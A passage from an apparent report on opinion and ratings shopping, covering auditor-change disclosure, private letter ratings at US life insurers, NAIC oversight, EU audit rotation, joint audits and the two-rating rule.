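Lennox's method depends on accurately predicting the opinion that a company did not receive. The prediction uses published figures, but managers know much more than those figures show. For example, a company that received a warning last year might since have arranged a new loan that will keep it in business. If it also hires a new auditor, who gives it a clean opinion, the switch may appear to have caused an improvement that came from the loan.

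The model can also miss opinion shopping when managers know more than the public does. An auditor may tell managers in November that a warning is almost certain, while the published figures imply a 10 percent risk. If the company then switches auditors, the model may class the change as innocent because the company appears to have had little reason to shop.

Auditors also choose their clients. Suppose 100 companies with going-concern opinions approach new auditors, who accept only the 50 that seem to be recovering. Those 50 receive few warnings, so the model predicts that switching would have helped all 100, including the 50 that no new auditor would accept. Researchers adjust for size, debt and profitability, but a new auditor will have looked at more than that before accepting a troubled client. This bias makes shopping look more effective than it is.

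Threats probably bias the estimates the other way. A client that secures a clean opinion by threatening to leave, as in the theories of catering, never has to change auditors, so the records show only a company that stayed and received a clean opinion. The model misses this case and also underestimates the risk of a warning for companies that stay. If auditors would have warned 50 percent of companies like those in the earlier example, but threats reduced that to 40 percent, the model would use 40 percent as the honest risk of staying. The measured gain from switching would then be 15 points, although the gap between the old auditors' honest judgement and the new auditors' opinions was 25.

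Researchers studying CDOs could compare the rating an agency published with the output of the agency's own model. But an auditor's draft opinion usually stays private, as does any argument with the client that changed it.

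## Disclosure rules and ratings the public never sees

Disclosure rules leave the client free to choose its expert but require it to reveal part of its search, so that outsiders can judge the opinion it ended up with.

### Reporting a change of auditor

A US public company that changes auditors must report it to the SEC within four business days, on a public form called the 8-K. The company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left by choice, whether the audit committee approved, and whether either of the auditor's last two reports contained reservations. It must also describe any recent disagreement that the auditor would have raised in its report if the two sides had not settled it. The old auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, which the company also files.

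In 1988 the SEC added questions aimed at opinion shopping. A company that changes auditors must now say whether, in the two years or so before the hire, it asked the new firm how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion the firm might give. If the answer influenced its accounting decision, the company must describe the issue and the new firm's view, and say whether it also consulted the old auditor.

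Since 1986, a professional standard has required a US accounting firm that receives such a question from another firm's client to consult the client's own auditor before answering. This second firm is supposed to learn all the relevant facts, including whether management is disputing the auditor's advice. In Rietberg's example of the manufacturer and its research subsidiary, the first firm would have told the second why it wanted to combine the accounts. A 2002 revision also barred firms from writing reports on hypothetical transactions. A company could have used such a report to bargain with its own auditor.

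In theory, these rules work against both selection and pressure. A new auditor who knows about the dispute is harder to mislead. Investors who read about it will be more suspicious of the switch, which gives the company more to lose by leaving. In Teoh's analysis, that makes the threat to leave less believable, so the old auditor has less reason to give in.

There is little evidence on how well disclosure rules prevent opinion shopping. Lennox found signs of successful shopping in both the United States and Britain, so the stricter American rules did not eliminate it. They may have reduced it, but his two estimates come from different periods and legal systems and cannot show by how much. The disclosures seem to contain useful information, since disagreements often preceded the suspicious switches that DeFond and his co-authors identified.

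A company can also limit what it has to disclose. If it leaves before its auditor has taken a position, there is no disagreement to report. It can also choose a lenient new firm by reputation, without consulting it first. The old auditor may not want to describe a dispute in public, because it could face a lawsuit or put off future clients.

### Preliminary ratings and the SEC's abandoned proposal

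After 2008, regulators turned their attention to ratings shopping. Coffee (2011) wrote in *Ratings Reform* that few disinterested observers doubted that inflated ratings and conflicts of interest had helped worsen the financial crisis.

In October 2009 the SEC proposed that a company using a credit rating to sell a registered security should also disclose any preliminary ratings from other agencies. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, the bias in ratings depends on investors not knowing which agencies a company has contacted. The proposal would have reduced that secrecy, and a company gains nothing by leaving a low rating unpublished if investors already know about it.

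The SEC never adopted the proposal. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from liability as experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in its registration documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC staff then let issuers of asset-backed securities leave out ratings that existing rules required them to disclose, because the market for new deals would otherwise have stalled.

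The European Union did adopt a similar rule. Its 2009 regulation required agencies to publish information about every structured security that an issuer submitted for a first review or preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then hired them. Karimov and colleagues found that investors in European deals still seemed to suspect shopping between 2014 and 2018, so there is little reason to think the rule ended it.

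Even complete disclosure of preliminary ratings would not reveal all ratings shopping. When an agency publishes its method, as S&P did for CDOs, a bank can work out the likely rating itself and never approach the agencies that would have been stricter.

### Opening the data to other agencies

The SEC adopted another remedy in December 2009, an amendment to its Rule 17g-5. A bank that hires an agency to rate a structured security must post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website at the same time. Other recognised agencies can then use the data to publish ratings that the bank did not request.

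A bank would find it harder to suppress an unwelcome rating if the agency it had dropped could publish one anyway. The hired agency would also know that a competitor could expose a lenient grade. To discourage agencies from looking at deals without rating them, the rule requires any agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate at least a tenth of them.

Although the rule made unsolicited ratings of new structured deals possible, they have remained rare. Analysing a deal takes time that nobody pays for, and an agency that embarrasses a bank may lose that bank's next deal. The requirement to rate a tenth of the deals they look at may also discourage agencies from looking. Agencies have sometimes published critical comments on deals they weren't hired to rate, which takes much less work than a full rating.

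### Paying before the rating is known

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with S&P, Moody's and Fitch on securities backed by subprime and other risky mortgages. Until then, an agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank chose it for the final rating. Under the agreement, the agencies would charge for each stage of their work, including the first review, whether or not the bank chose them. They would also publish information about the deals they had reviewed, so investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency and then dropped it.

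In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency that is paid early receives the same fee whatever rating it gives, so it gains nothing from the current deal by inflating the rating. But it can still gain future business that way, because the bank can take its next deal elsewhere.

Early payment makes each abandoned rating more expensive, but it does less to prevent selection. In the CDO market, a second AAA rating was worth about three times its price, so a bank that had to pay in advance would still gain on average from trying another agency if the chance of getting AAA were better than one in three. Once it has paid, the bank can't save the fee by dropping a good rating, but it can still hide a bad one. The agreement therefore needed its disclosure requirement as well as its new fees.

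The agreement lasted 42 months, and banks had almost stopped issuing the securities it covered by the time it began, so nobody learned much from it.

### Private ratings at US life insurers

These rules were meant to expose more of the rating process, but over the same period private letter ratings, which the public never sees, became much more common. US life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, or 1.5 and 12.2 percent of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a working paper by Li, Oh and Ricciardi, which the investment writer Swedroe summarises in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*.

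Some insurers rely on these ratings far more than others. According to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, they cover 36 percent of the portfolio at Everlake, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, and 24 percent at Athene, owned by Apollo. Three smaller agencies, KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones, supply about 86 percent of life insurers' private letter ratings, while S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate public ones.

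Insurers want high ratings because state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), require them to hold more capital against riskier bonds and usually judge the risk by the rating. On a $100 million bond, an insurer must hold about $1.5 million if the rating is BBB and about $3.2 million if it is BB+, two notches lower. A private letter rating from a recognised agency counts the same as a public one.

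Investors in this market often pay for the rating, but they lack the interest in accuracy that subscribers once had. An inflated rating lets an insurer hold less capital while collecting the higher yield of a riskier bond. Insurers and their asset managers say instead that they use private letters because borrowers want to keep commercial information confidential.

### Losses at the same rating

Li, Oh and Ricciardi tested whether a private grade means the same as a public one. Insurers must tell regulators whether each bond's grade comes from a public rating, a private letter or analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office. The researchers followed 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025, with more than 2.8 million annual observations of their bond holdings. They compared how often insurers had to write down bonds for lasting credit losses when the grade was the same but its source differed.

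Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer such a write-down within a year. The losses were still uncommon, at less than 1 percent, during fairly good years for borrowers. Among bonds from the same company, the gap was larger and came mainly from speculative grades, where it reached 4 to 7 percentage points. The researchers estimated that private ratings were 2.5 to 3.3 notches too high on average. Agencies also downgraded privately rated bonds less often, and when insurers wrote these bonds down, the losses were larger.

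Some of the evidence looks like opinion shopping in the strict sense. When a bond moved from an NAIC grade to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell, whereas rises and falls were about equally common among bonds that moved to a public rating. An earlier NAIC review of 109 securities similarly found that their private ratings were on average three notches above the grades NAIC staff had given them. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported the staff's warning that unadjusted private ratings could leave insurers with too little capital. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the review for "further editorial work" and has not reissued it.

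These comparisons cannot show how inflated private ratings are in general, because the bonds that moved are not a representative sample. Insurers had a reason to seek a private letter mainly when they expected a better rating than the NAIC's. That selection is also good evidence that insurers look for the more favourable opinion.

The researchers argue that public ratings face market discipline, because investors can compare them with later events and stop trusting an agency that is often wrong. To test this, they looked at bonds that had a private rating at one insurer and a public rating at another, and the gap in accuracy disappeared. But only 1.7 to 3.4 percent of privately rated bonds had a public rating in any year, and these bonds probably differed from the rest in other ways. A borrower willing to have a public rating may be safer or easier to analyse.

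### Separating default risk from liquidity

In *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Drexler and Polacek (2026) started from the yields that buyers demand. A high yield may mean that investors think a bond is riskier than its rating suggests. It may also mean that the bond is hard to sell (liquidity risk). Ratings are not supposed to measure liquidity, so yields alone would exaggerate rating inflation.

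They first compared about 57,000 bonds and asset-backed securities that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Among those with the same grade, bought in the same quarter and similar in maturity, seniority and other features, the privately rated ones paid 1.26 percentage points more. That is about the difference between public ratings of A− and BBB−, which are three notches apart. The difference varied widely by type of security. It was 2.22 points for corporate bonds sold to the general public but rated privately, a small minority of the sample. It was 0.59 points for private placements, which borrowers sell directly to a few investors and which made up about half of the privately rated securities.

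Drexler and Polacek then compared defaults, counting a bond as defaulted if an insurer later reported it in the lowest of the NAIC's six main risk classes. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than similar bonds with the same public grade, a difference of about one notch. The difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches, in the safer half of the sample, and there was none in the riskier half. The three notches of extra risk in their abstract therefore do not describe the default risk of the average privately rated bond, although Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, a Swedish news report, presented the figure as an average.

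The difference in defaults almost vanished between bonds with the same yield instead of the same rating. The insurers that bought the bonds had apparently seen the extra risk and charged for it. The harm is mainly to the capital rule, which is based on the letter grade and not the price.

To measure liquidity, Drexler and Polacek examined how the price moved when insurers sold bonds. They estimated two costs for privately rated bonds, each expressed as extra yield:

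- a fixed cost of 0.11 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero
- a further 0.36 points if an insurer sold the entire amount of the issue that life insurers held

The total is 0.47 points. They put the default risk at roughly the gap between public ratings of BBB and BBB−, which is 0.57 points. Together the two would account for 1.04 of the 1.26 points. This split is rough. Few sales involve the whole amount, so the usual cost of selling should be lower than estimated. But insurers that need cash tend to sell their most liquid bonds first, which biases the estimate downward.

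The default results rest on just 64 defaults among privately rated bonds and 172 among publicly rated ones, and the half-point difference across the whole sample is only marginally significant. Drexler and Polacek found the inflation among safer bonds, while Li, Oh and Ricciardi, who compared bonds from the same company, found it mostly among speculative ones. The two papers used different measures of loss and different samples, and neither result explains the other.

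### Did the capital rules cause it?

Both papers used a change in the NAIC's capital rules to find out why insurers turned to private ratings. In 2021 the NAIC split its six risk classes, each with one capital charge, into 20 finer grades. BB+ and BB− bonds had both carried a charge of 4.46 percent of their value. The charge fell to 3.15 percent for BB+ bonds and rose to 6.02 percent for BB− bonds. Insurers that had filled their portfolios with the riskiest bonds in each old class lost the most from the change.

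Confidentiality does not seem to be the only reason insurers used private ratings, because those that stood to lose more from the new rules used them more. Drexler and Polacek calculated how much the rules would raise each insurer's charges on the bonds it held at the end of 2017, when the NAIC had already proposed the change. Among insurers with more than $1 billion in assets, those facing larger increases already held more privately rated bonds by 2018. The effect peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Li, Oh and Ricciardi also found that insurers facing larger increases moved further into private ratings, especially of speculative bonds.

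Drexler and Polacek suggest that stricter NAIC rules on private ratings may explain why the effect faded:

- For 2019, insurers had to prove that each private rating on a recently issued bond existed and was updated every year.
- From 2022 they had to give the NAIC the agency's report explaining each private rating. Since 2024, a bond without a report has received a grade equivalent to CCC and a capital charge of 23.8 percent.
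- From January 2026, regulators and NAIC staff could challenge a rating that they considered unreasonable, for example because the bond's yield was out of line with its grade.

Their result shows only that the insurers hit hardest by the 2021 change no longer stood out. It does not show that private ratings became rarer or more accurate, and privately rated holdings kept growing. Li, Oh and Ricciardi studied the more detailed reporting that began in 2020 and found no significant improvement in the accuracy of private ratings. They did not test the effect of the power to challenge ratings because it is too recent.

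A regulator also needs enough staff to use the information it receives. According to Swedroe, the number of privately rated securities that the NAIC's valuation office must review has grown more than tenfold since 2018, while the office has about as many analysts as before. The number of filings the office failed to finish by the end of the year rose from about 800 to more than 2,000.

### The agencies and insurers reply

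KBRA published the most detailed reply. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for the agency, object that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default. They also argue that Li, Oh and Ricciardi inferred the rating gap instead of observing it, and that the strongest results in that study come from speculative bonds, which make up about 10 percent of privately rated holdings. Li, Oh and Ricciardi's data do not show which agency rated each bond, so they cannot say whether one agency was lenient or all of them were.

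The objection about individual agencies is strong. The Chicago Fed paper, which came out three months later, weakened the argument that the problem is confined to speculative bonds, because it found the excess defaults in the safer half of its sample. It also used a measure closer to default than write-downs are.

The two sides also disagree about how much the inflation matters. Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimated that lowering every private rating by two notches would have raised insurers' required capital by about $4.5 billion in an average year from 2021 to 2025. Swedroe also cites a cumulative shortfall of $22.6 billion, but adding the years together is misleading, because an insurer that is $1 million short for five years needs only $1 million. Cox and colleagues put the increase at about $4 billion, or 0.5 percent of the capital the industry holds. Their figures imply a rise of about 4.6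 percent in the required minimum. The industry as a whole could easily afford either amount, but industry-wide figures reveal little about the effect on an insurer with a third of its portfolio in privately rated investments.

Morningstar DBRS told the press that the Columbia paper contained "egregious errors and assumptions", according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Morningstar DBRS and KBRA both said they apply the same standards to private and public ratings. The insurer MassMutual, which has private ratings on 24 percent of its rated credit, defended its record of more than five decades in private lending.

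Egan-Jones declined to comment on the paper, but its founder, Sean Egan, separately defended the firm's output. In 2025, about 25 analysts produced more than 3,200 private ratings, or roughly one per analyst every two working days. Egan attributes this output to investment in technology, including artificial intelligence, and says his firm brings competition to a market dominated by three agencies. Realtid reports that the investment firms Blue Owl, Carlyle and Apollo have stated in fund documents that they do not accept Egan-Jones's ratings.

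S&P, which rates insurers, does its own analysis of a bond in an insurer's portfolio when it is uncomfortable with another agency's rating, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025).

### The NAIC's new checks on rating agencies

For most bonds, the NAIC has accepted recognised agencies' ratings automatically since 2004. More than 152,000 securities received their grades this way in 2024. For mortgage securities, the NAIC instead hired its own modellers after the financial crisis. In 2025 it hired the accounting firm PwC to help design a way of checking the agencies, and published a first draft in May 2026.

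Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) describes the framework's four parts. The NAIC would first identify where an agency's ratings matter most to insurers, then analyse past data for signs of risk, test individual ratings and methods in detail, and report its findings each year. If it found problems, it would start with closer monitoring and further tests. The Royal Gazette reported that the NAIC might eventually bar agencies with persistent problems.

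Hilton (2026) reported in *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* that insurers, agencies and trade groups sent in about 90 pages of objections. Some argued that the NAIC would be regulating rating agencies, which federal law leaves to the SEC. The chair of the working group answered that it would not tell agencies how to rate, but would only decide, as a user of ratings, which ones it could rely on.

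The NAIC's Financial Condition Committee adopted the framework on November 17, 2026, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), but its published summary gave no starting date. The October draft would let agencies the NAIC already recognises keep that status provisionally for 36 months after the start if they meet conditions such as supplying data. If the adopted version keeps that period, the NAIC may not make its first full judgement of an agency until about 2030.

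A separate proposal would require insurers to report the total value of their privately rated bonds and the share rated by each agency, possibly from the end of 2027. Regulators could then see which insurers depend heavily on a single agency. Testing whether that agency's ratings are too generous would still require knowing which agency rated each bond.

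## Mandatory rotation and joint audits

Mandatory rotation and joint audits both limit what a client can gain from choosing its auditor. Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client, so the auditor has less future income to lose by displeasing it. A joint audit requires two firms to sign the report, so a client that wants a lenient opinion has to find two lenient firms.

### How an end date changes the auditor's incentives

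Suppose a client brings its auditor a profit of $100,000 a year, and the auditor discounts future money at 10 percent a year. If the auditor expects to keep the client indefinitely, the relationship is worth $1 million. If the law requires a new auditor after ten years, the remaining profit is worth about $576,000 at the end of the first year, $379,000 after the fifth and $91,000 after the ninth, and in the tenth year the auditor has no future profit from the client to protect.

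Suppose also that approving doubtful accounts would cost the auditor $300,000 on average in lawsuits and lost business. With no end date, the auditor always gains by being lenient. With a ten-year limit, it gains only in the first six years, while at least four years remain. Only a limit of four years or less would give it a reason to be strict from the start.

The effect may be weaker than this in the early years, because fees can adjust. In DeAngelo's account, firms bid below cost to win a client and earn the loss back later. A firm that has to recover $500,000 has that much at stake just after it wins the client, whether it has four years to recover the money or nine, although the stake disappears sooner with the shorter term.

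An end date also means that another firm will soon look at the same accounts. An auditor that finds a mistake in its own earlier work has a reason to keep quiet about it, but a new firm has much less reason to. The old firm knows this when it decides what to approve.

The main drawback is that a new auditor lacks its predecessor's knowledge of the client. Lennox found that audits became less accurate after British companies changed auditors, but most of those companies chose to change, so the finding is an imperfect guide to changes required by law. Auditors appointed under mandatory rotation would have much the same problem of inexperience, though, and it grows as the limit shortens. With a ten-year limit, at least a tenth of all audits would come from a firm in its first year with the client, and with a four-year limit, at least a quarter would.

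Mandatory rotation also makes a company change auditors every few years but lets it choose the new one. In Teoh's analysis, investors' suspicion of an auditor change deters companies from switching. Investors learn nothing from a change that the law requires, so a company can use it to pick a more lenient firm without arousing that suspicion. According to the American Accounting Association, Choi and his co-authors drew a similar lesson from their own results. They called for ways to curb opportunistic switches and suggested that regulators might intervene in the choice of the new auditor.

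### The European rules of 2014

The European Union introduced firm rotation in an audit regulation adopted in 2014. It applies to "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The basic limit is ten years, but each member state can shorten it or allow extensions:

| Situation | Longest time with one audit firm |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 10 years, or fewer if the country chooses |
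| The company holds a public tender when the basic period ends | up to 20 years |
| The company appoints a second firm for a joint audit when the basic period ends | up to 24 years |
| The national regulator grants an exceptional extension | up to 2 more years |

An audit firm that reaches its limit cannot audit the company again for four years, and neither can other members of its network within the EU. Years the company spent with a firm that the auditor has since acquired or merged with also count toward the limit.

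The partners in charge must leave the audit after seven years at most and stay away for three. Audit firms must also rotate their other senior staff, but gradually, one person at a time, which preserves some knowledge of the client. The CEAOB, a committee of the EU's national audit regulators, says these limits are meant to reduce the "familiarity threat", the risk that an auditor grows too close to a client to challenge it.

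The extension by tender weakens the incentive rotation is supposed to create. In the earlier example, the auditor became strict after the sixth year because it had little left to lose. Suppose it can now bid for a second ten-year term, with an even chance of winning if the client is happy and no chance otherwise. It then has about $370,000 at stake in the ninth year instead of $91,000, and about $307,000 in the tenth instead of nothing. Both exceed the $300,000 that leniency would cost it, so it gains by being lenient throughout the first ten years.

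The regulation sets rules to make the tender fair. The company's audit committee runs the tender, must offer the board at least two candidates, and must give reasons for preferring one of them. The company must give bidders its selection criteria in advance and consider any published findings from regulators' inspections of the firms. It cannot exclude smaller firms, meaning those that earned less than 15 percent of the country's public-interest audit fees in the previous year. If the regulator asks, the company must be able to show that it ran the process fairly.

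These rules make it harder to hire a firm with a poor inspection record. They do less to stop a company from learning how accommodating each bidder would be, because the company may negotiate with bidders directly during the tender. A company that dislikes its auditor's views can also decline to reappoint the firm long before the rotation limit, since the first appointment can be as short as one year unless national law sets a longer minimum.

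To limit the knowledge lost when auditors change, the regulation also requires the outgoing firm to give its successor access to the additional reports it wrote in previous years and to information it passed to regulators. This should help a new auditor learn of old disputes, which the new auditors in the 1984 savings and loan case never asked about.

Partner rotation costs less than firm rotation, because colleagues who know the client stay on. It can also interrupt a friendship, or a partner's dependence on one client for pay and promotion. But the audit firm keeps the client and chooses the new partner, so its interest in future fees doesn't change. Chen and colleagues found that in China, companies that were important to an audit firm were better at obtaining a more lenient partner. Mandatory rotation could give such clients a regular opportunity to ask for one. But the evidence concerns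 partner changes in general, and cannot show whether mandatory changes have the same result.

### The American proposal

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the lead audit partner to change every five years but let companies keep the same audit firm. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act had created to regulate auditors, proposed making companies change firms as well. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to prohibit such a rule, and the board backed away, according to Accounting Today's *Increased Audit Competition Leads to Opinion Shopping*.

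Supporters of rotation assumed that it would improve companies' accounts by breaking up long, comfortable relationships between companies and their auditors and by increasing competition for audits. Accounting Today pointed to research by Newton and colleagues that challenges the assumption about competition. They found that companies shopped more successfully for clean opinions on internal control where audit firms competed strongly for clients.

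That study is a reason for caution about rotation but does not test it. It compared markets with more and less competition, in which a firm that won a client could still hope to keep it for decades. Rotation would make firms compete for clients more often and make each client worth less to the firm that won it. Firms might therefore compete harder to win a client but have less reason to give in to it later, and the study cannot show which effect would be larger.

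### Rotating rating agencies

The EU also tried rotation for credit ratings, in a much narrower form. *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) explained that an agency that rates the same issuer for years may become too sympathetic to it and has a reason to give favourable ratings to keep the business. Issuers also hesitate to change agencies because investors may take the change as a sign of trouble. If every issuer has to change regularly, investors have no reason to worry when one does.

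The rule applies only to resecuritisations, which are structured securities backed by tranches of earlier deals, like the CDOs of asset-backed securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. After rating such deals for four years, an agency may not rate new ones whose underlying assets came from the same business (the originator). The ban lasts as long as the agency's expired contract did, up to four years.

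Lawmakers applied the rule to the originator because the legal issuer of a resecuritisation is usually a shell company created for a single deal, which would never reach a four-year limit. They chose resecuritisations partly because these had performed badly and partly because little knowledge should be lost when agencies rotate. An agency that has followed a manufacturer for ten years understands the business that will repay the debt, but each resecuritisation is a new pool that any agency must analyse from scratch.

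The rule still lets an agency monitor deals it has already rated and publish ratings that nobody paid for. Rotation does not apply if at least four agencies each rate more than a tenth of the originator's outstanding resecuritisations, since the originator then already receives several views. The rule also exempts agencies with fewer than 50 employees in the ratings business, or less than €10 million in yearly revenue from it, so that new agencies can keep the clients they win.

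The exemption for small agencies helps new competitors, but these agencies also have the fewest other clients to lose if they cater to one client. By DeAngelo's argument about auditors, having fewer clients to lose makes leniency more tempting.

The rule had almost no effect in its first years. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, reported in its *Technical advice on competition, choice and conflicts of interest* (2015) that nobody had yet had to apply it. The market for resecuritisations had not recovered from the crisis, and ESMA concluded that it was, in hindsight, a poor place to test rotation. The European Commission's *Alternative tools to external credit ratings, the credit rating market and industry* (2016) found that the situation had not changed and called it premature to extend rotation to other securities.

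Issuers, investors and agencies that answered ESMA's questions mostly opposed a wider rule. They argued that:

- a first rating takes far more work than updating an old one, and new analysts need a long time to understand a bank
- ratings would change because agencies use different methods and scales, even when the borrower's condition had not changed, and some investors might then have to sell
- an agency that must give up its clients anyway has less reason to build a record of accurate ratings.

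Many of these respondents would bear the costs of rotation or lose business through it, so their opposition is unsurprising. Their last argument is still serious, because in theories of catering, reputation is the main force that keeps a rating agency honest. Rotation reduces what an agency can earn from an issuer by being lenient, but it can also reduce what it can earn by being accurate.

Respondents also objected to a hand-over file like the one the EU requires auditors to provide. An agency that received its predecessor's analysis might find it hard to justify a different grade, and the issuer could use the file to contest an unwelcome rating, which one issuer saw as an advantage. The file could also tempt the new agency to copy the old analysis, which would defeat the purpose of changing agencies. ESMA concluded that the file was unlikely to solve the problem of continuity. The same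 concerns apply to some degree to audits.

### Two signatures on one report

In a joint audit, the client cannot publish a clean opinion unless both firms agree to it. If each firm independently accepts an unsound case 20 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, a client that can approach three firms has about a 49 percent chance of finding one that accepts, but only about a 10 percent chance of finding two. With five firms, the chances rise to 67 and 26 percent.

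Those figures depend on the firms judging independently. If all of them always reached the same conclusion, requiring a second signature would make no difference. Large audit firms train their staff in the same standards and compete for the same clients, so the real benefit must be smaller than calculated.

A joint audit can also make client pressure less effective, because two firms that share the work and the fees each have less to lose if the client leaves. In the earlier example of DeAngelo's argument, a small firm stood to lose $500,000 in future profit by objecting to a client's accounts and $250,000 on average by approving them. If it shared the client equally with another firm, its future profit would be $250,000, and it would no longer gain by approving the accounts.

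In a joint audit, the client could dismiss the firm that objects and keep the one that doesn't. But the remaining firm would know about the dispute, and a replacement could ask it what had happened. If the two firms changed at different times, joint audits could also make rotation less costly, because the remaining firm would retain some knowledge of the company. The EU encourages companies to add a second auditor by letting those with joint audits keep their first auditor longer.

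### Leaving the work to the other firm

In what they describe as the first theoretical study of joint audits, *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) showed that a joint audit by one large and one small firm can produce less precise evidence than an audit by a single firm, because each firm has a reason to rely on the other's effort. This contradicts the usual argument for joint audits, that two firms should gather more precise evidence than one.

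Joint auditors who share liability may skip a test that a single auditor would run. As a simplified example, suppose an extra test costs $60,000 and reduces the chance of a failed audit by one percentage point, and a failed audit would cost $10 million in damages. The test prevents an expected loss of $100,000, so a single auditor has good reason to run it. If two firms share the damages equally, the test saves each of them only $50,000, so neither will pay for it alone.

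The result is different when one firm is much larger. If the large firm would pay 80 percent of the damages, the test saves it $80,000 and it still has a reason to do the work. The small firm saves only $20,000 and will skip any test that costs more, so its part of the audit gets less attention than a single auditor would give it.

Deng and colleagues also compared fees under joint and single audits and derived testable predictions. Their result shows a danger in pairing a large firm with a smaller one, as European policymakers wanted, but does not mean that every joint audit is worse. Velte (2017) notes that the Commission's 2010 discussion paper proposed pairing a Big Four firm with a smaller one, both to reduce the dominance of the largest firms and to improve audits. A rule requiring two large firms would avoid that pairing but do nothing for smaller competitors.

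A client with two auditors can also shop for opinions without replacing either of them. It can take a disputed transaction first to the firm that seems more flexible, then use that firm's answer to persuade the other. Bankers did something similar when they selectively told one rating agency what another had indicated. A joint audit protects better if both firms reach their own conclusions before the client tells either one what the other thinks.

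### France, Denmark and the European debate

France has required joint audits since 1966, Velte reports. Denmark also required them but dropped the rule in 2005. The Commission considered making them compulsory across the EU, partly to limit the disruption if one of the Big Four collapsed as Arthur Andersen had. It gave up the plan after looking at Denmark's decision and consulting companies, auditors and other interested parties.

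Denmark's repeal of its joint audit rule is weak evidence about opinion shopping. A government can abandon a rule because it is expensive or unpopular, even if the rule improves audits. Evidence from France is not decisive either, because France has required joint audits for decades and there is no recent period when the same companies had a single auditor. To separate the effect of a second auditor from other national differences, researchers would need to compare the same companies before and after a rule change, ideally alongside similar companies that the change did not affect.

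The 2014 regulation lets national governments decide whether to require companies to appoint more than one audit firm. They may also allow the 24-year limit for companies that choose joint audits voluntarily. The Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom have discussed compulsory joint audits since then.

### The European rule of two ratings

A 2013 EU regulation requires any issuer that wants a rating for a structured security to hire at least two agencies, which must rate it independently. According to the EU, agencies had not always rated these complex products well enough, and two agencies could provide "different and competing assessments".

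Before 2008, most AAA-rated CDO debt had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, but the second rating gave buyers little protection because both agencies had underestimated how many mortgages could default together.

Under the rule as amended (European Union, 2024), the two agencies cannot belong to the same group, own shares in each other or share board members. These independence conditions cover ownership and control, but they would not stop a banker from telling one agency about the other's preliminary result, or two separately owned agencies from relying on the same assumptions about house prices.

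Another provision requires an issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies to consider one with no more than 10 percent of the market, and to document its decision if it doesn't hire one. A smaller agency may use different methods, which would make its mistakes less likely to match those of the largest agencies. But the issuer can still choose a small agency whose methods suit its loans.

Unlike a joint audit, the two-rating rule does not require the agencies to agree. An issuer can still ask three agencies for ratings and publish the best two. A client cannot do this with a joint audit, because it must appoint both firms before it knows their opinions.

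For resecuritisations, the EU's rotation and two-rating rules could together prevent ratings shopping. If only three agencies can rate a deal and rotation bars one of them, the issuer has to publish the ratings of the other two. Those ratings would be free of selection bias if the agencies were honest, although the issuer could still redesign the deal or abandon it. The two agencies would also have little fear of losing the deal to a competitor, which could let them charge more.

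ESMA reported in 2015 that there were too few agencies for both rules to be followed. It said separately that most of the 24 agencies registered in the EU specialised in one kind of security or one country. Karimov and his co-authors report mixed results for the years after the reforms, with less agreement between agencies but continuing signs of shopping.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The collapse of the construction and services company Carillion in 2018 led to several years of proposals to reform auditing in the United Kingdom. One was "managed shared audit", which Board Agenda's *UK government will not yet draft audit reform bill* (2026) describes as a way to give smaller "challenger" firms a part in large companies' audits. In a shared audit, a smaller firm examines part of a group, such as some of its subsidiaries, while the main auditor signs the report on the whole group. This gives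 smaller firms experience but protects less against opinion shopping than a joint audit does, because the client still needs only one firm to approve the group's accounts.

In July 2025 the government delayed its audit bill, saying that Parliament did not have time for it. According to Mondaq's *Update on the audit reform and corporate governance bill*, a minister confirmed that September that the government still intended to create a stronger regulator, to be called the Corporate Reporting Authority. The government abandoned the bill on January 20, 2026, according to *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The government said the changes would cost large companies too much, and the minister responsible wrote that it "would not be right" to prioritise them while the government was trying to reduce administrative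 burdens.

ECO's *Iniciativa de Bruxelas para reformar supervisão das auditoras europeias* (2026), a Portuguese news report, says that the European Commission will propose changes to the EU's supervision of auditors in the first quarter of 2027, as part of a wider package on banking. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, has said that the Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB) has coordinated national regulators well but has no legal authority, budget or staff of its own. The committee's chair has asked for powers that could make it the single supervisor of European audit firms.

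A single supervisor could apply the rotation limits more consistently, for example when firms dispute how long an engagement has lasted. It would not by itself remove the differences between countries, because the 2014 regulation lets each country decide whether to allow the 20-year and 24-year extensions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would have to approve any new powers for the supervisor.

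## Assigned raters, assigned auditors and investor-paid ratings

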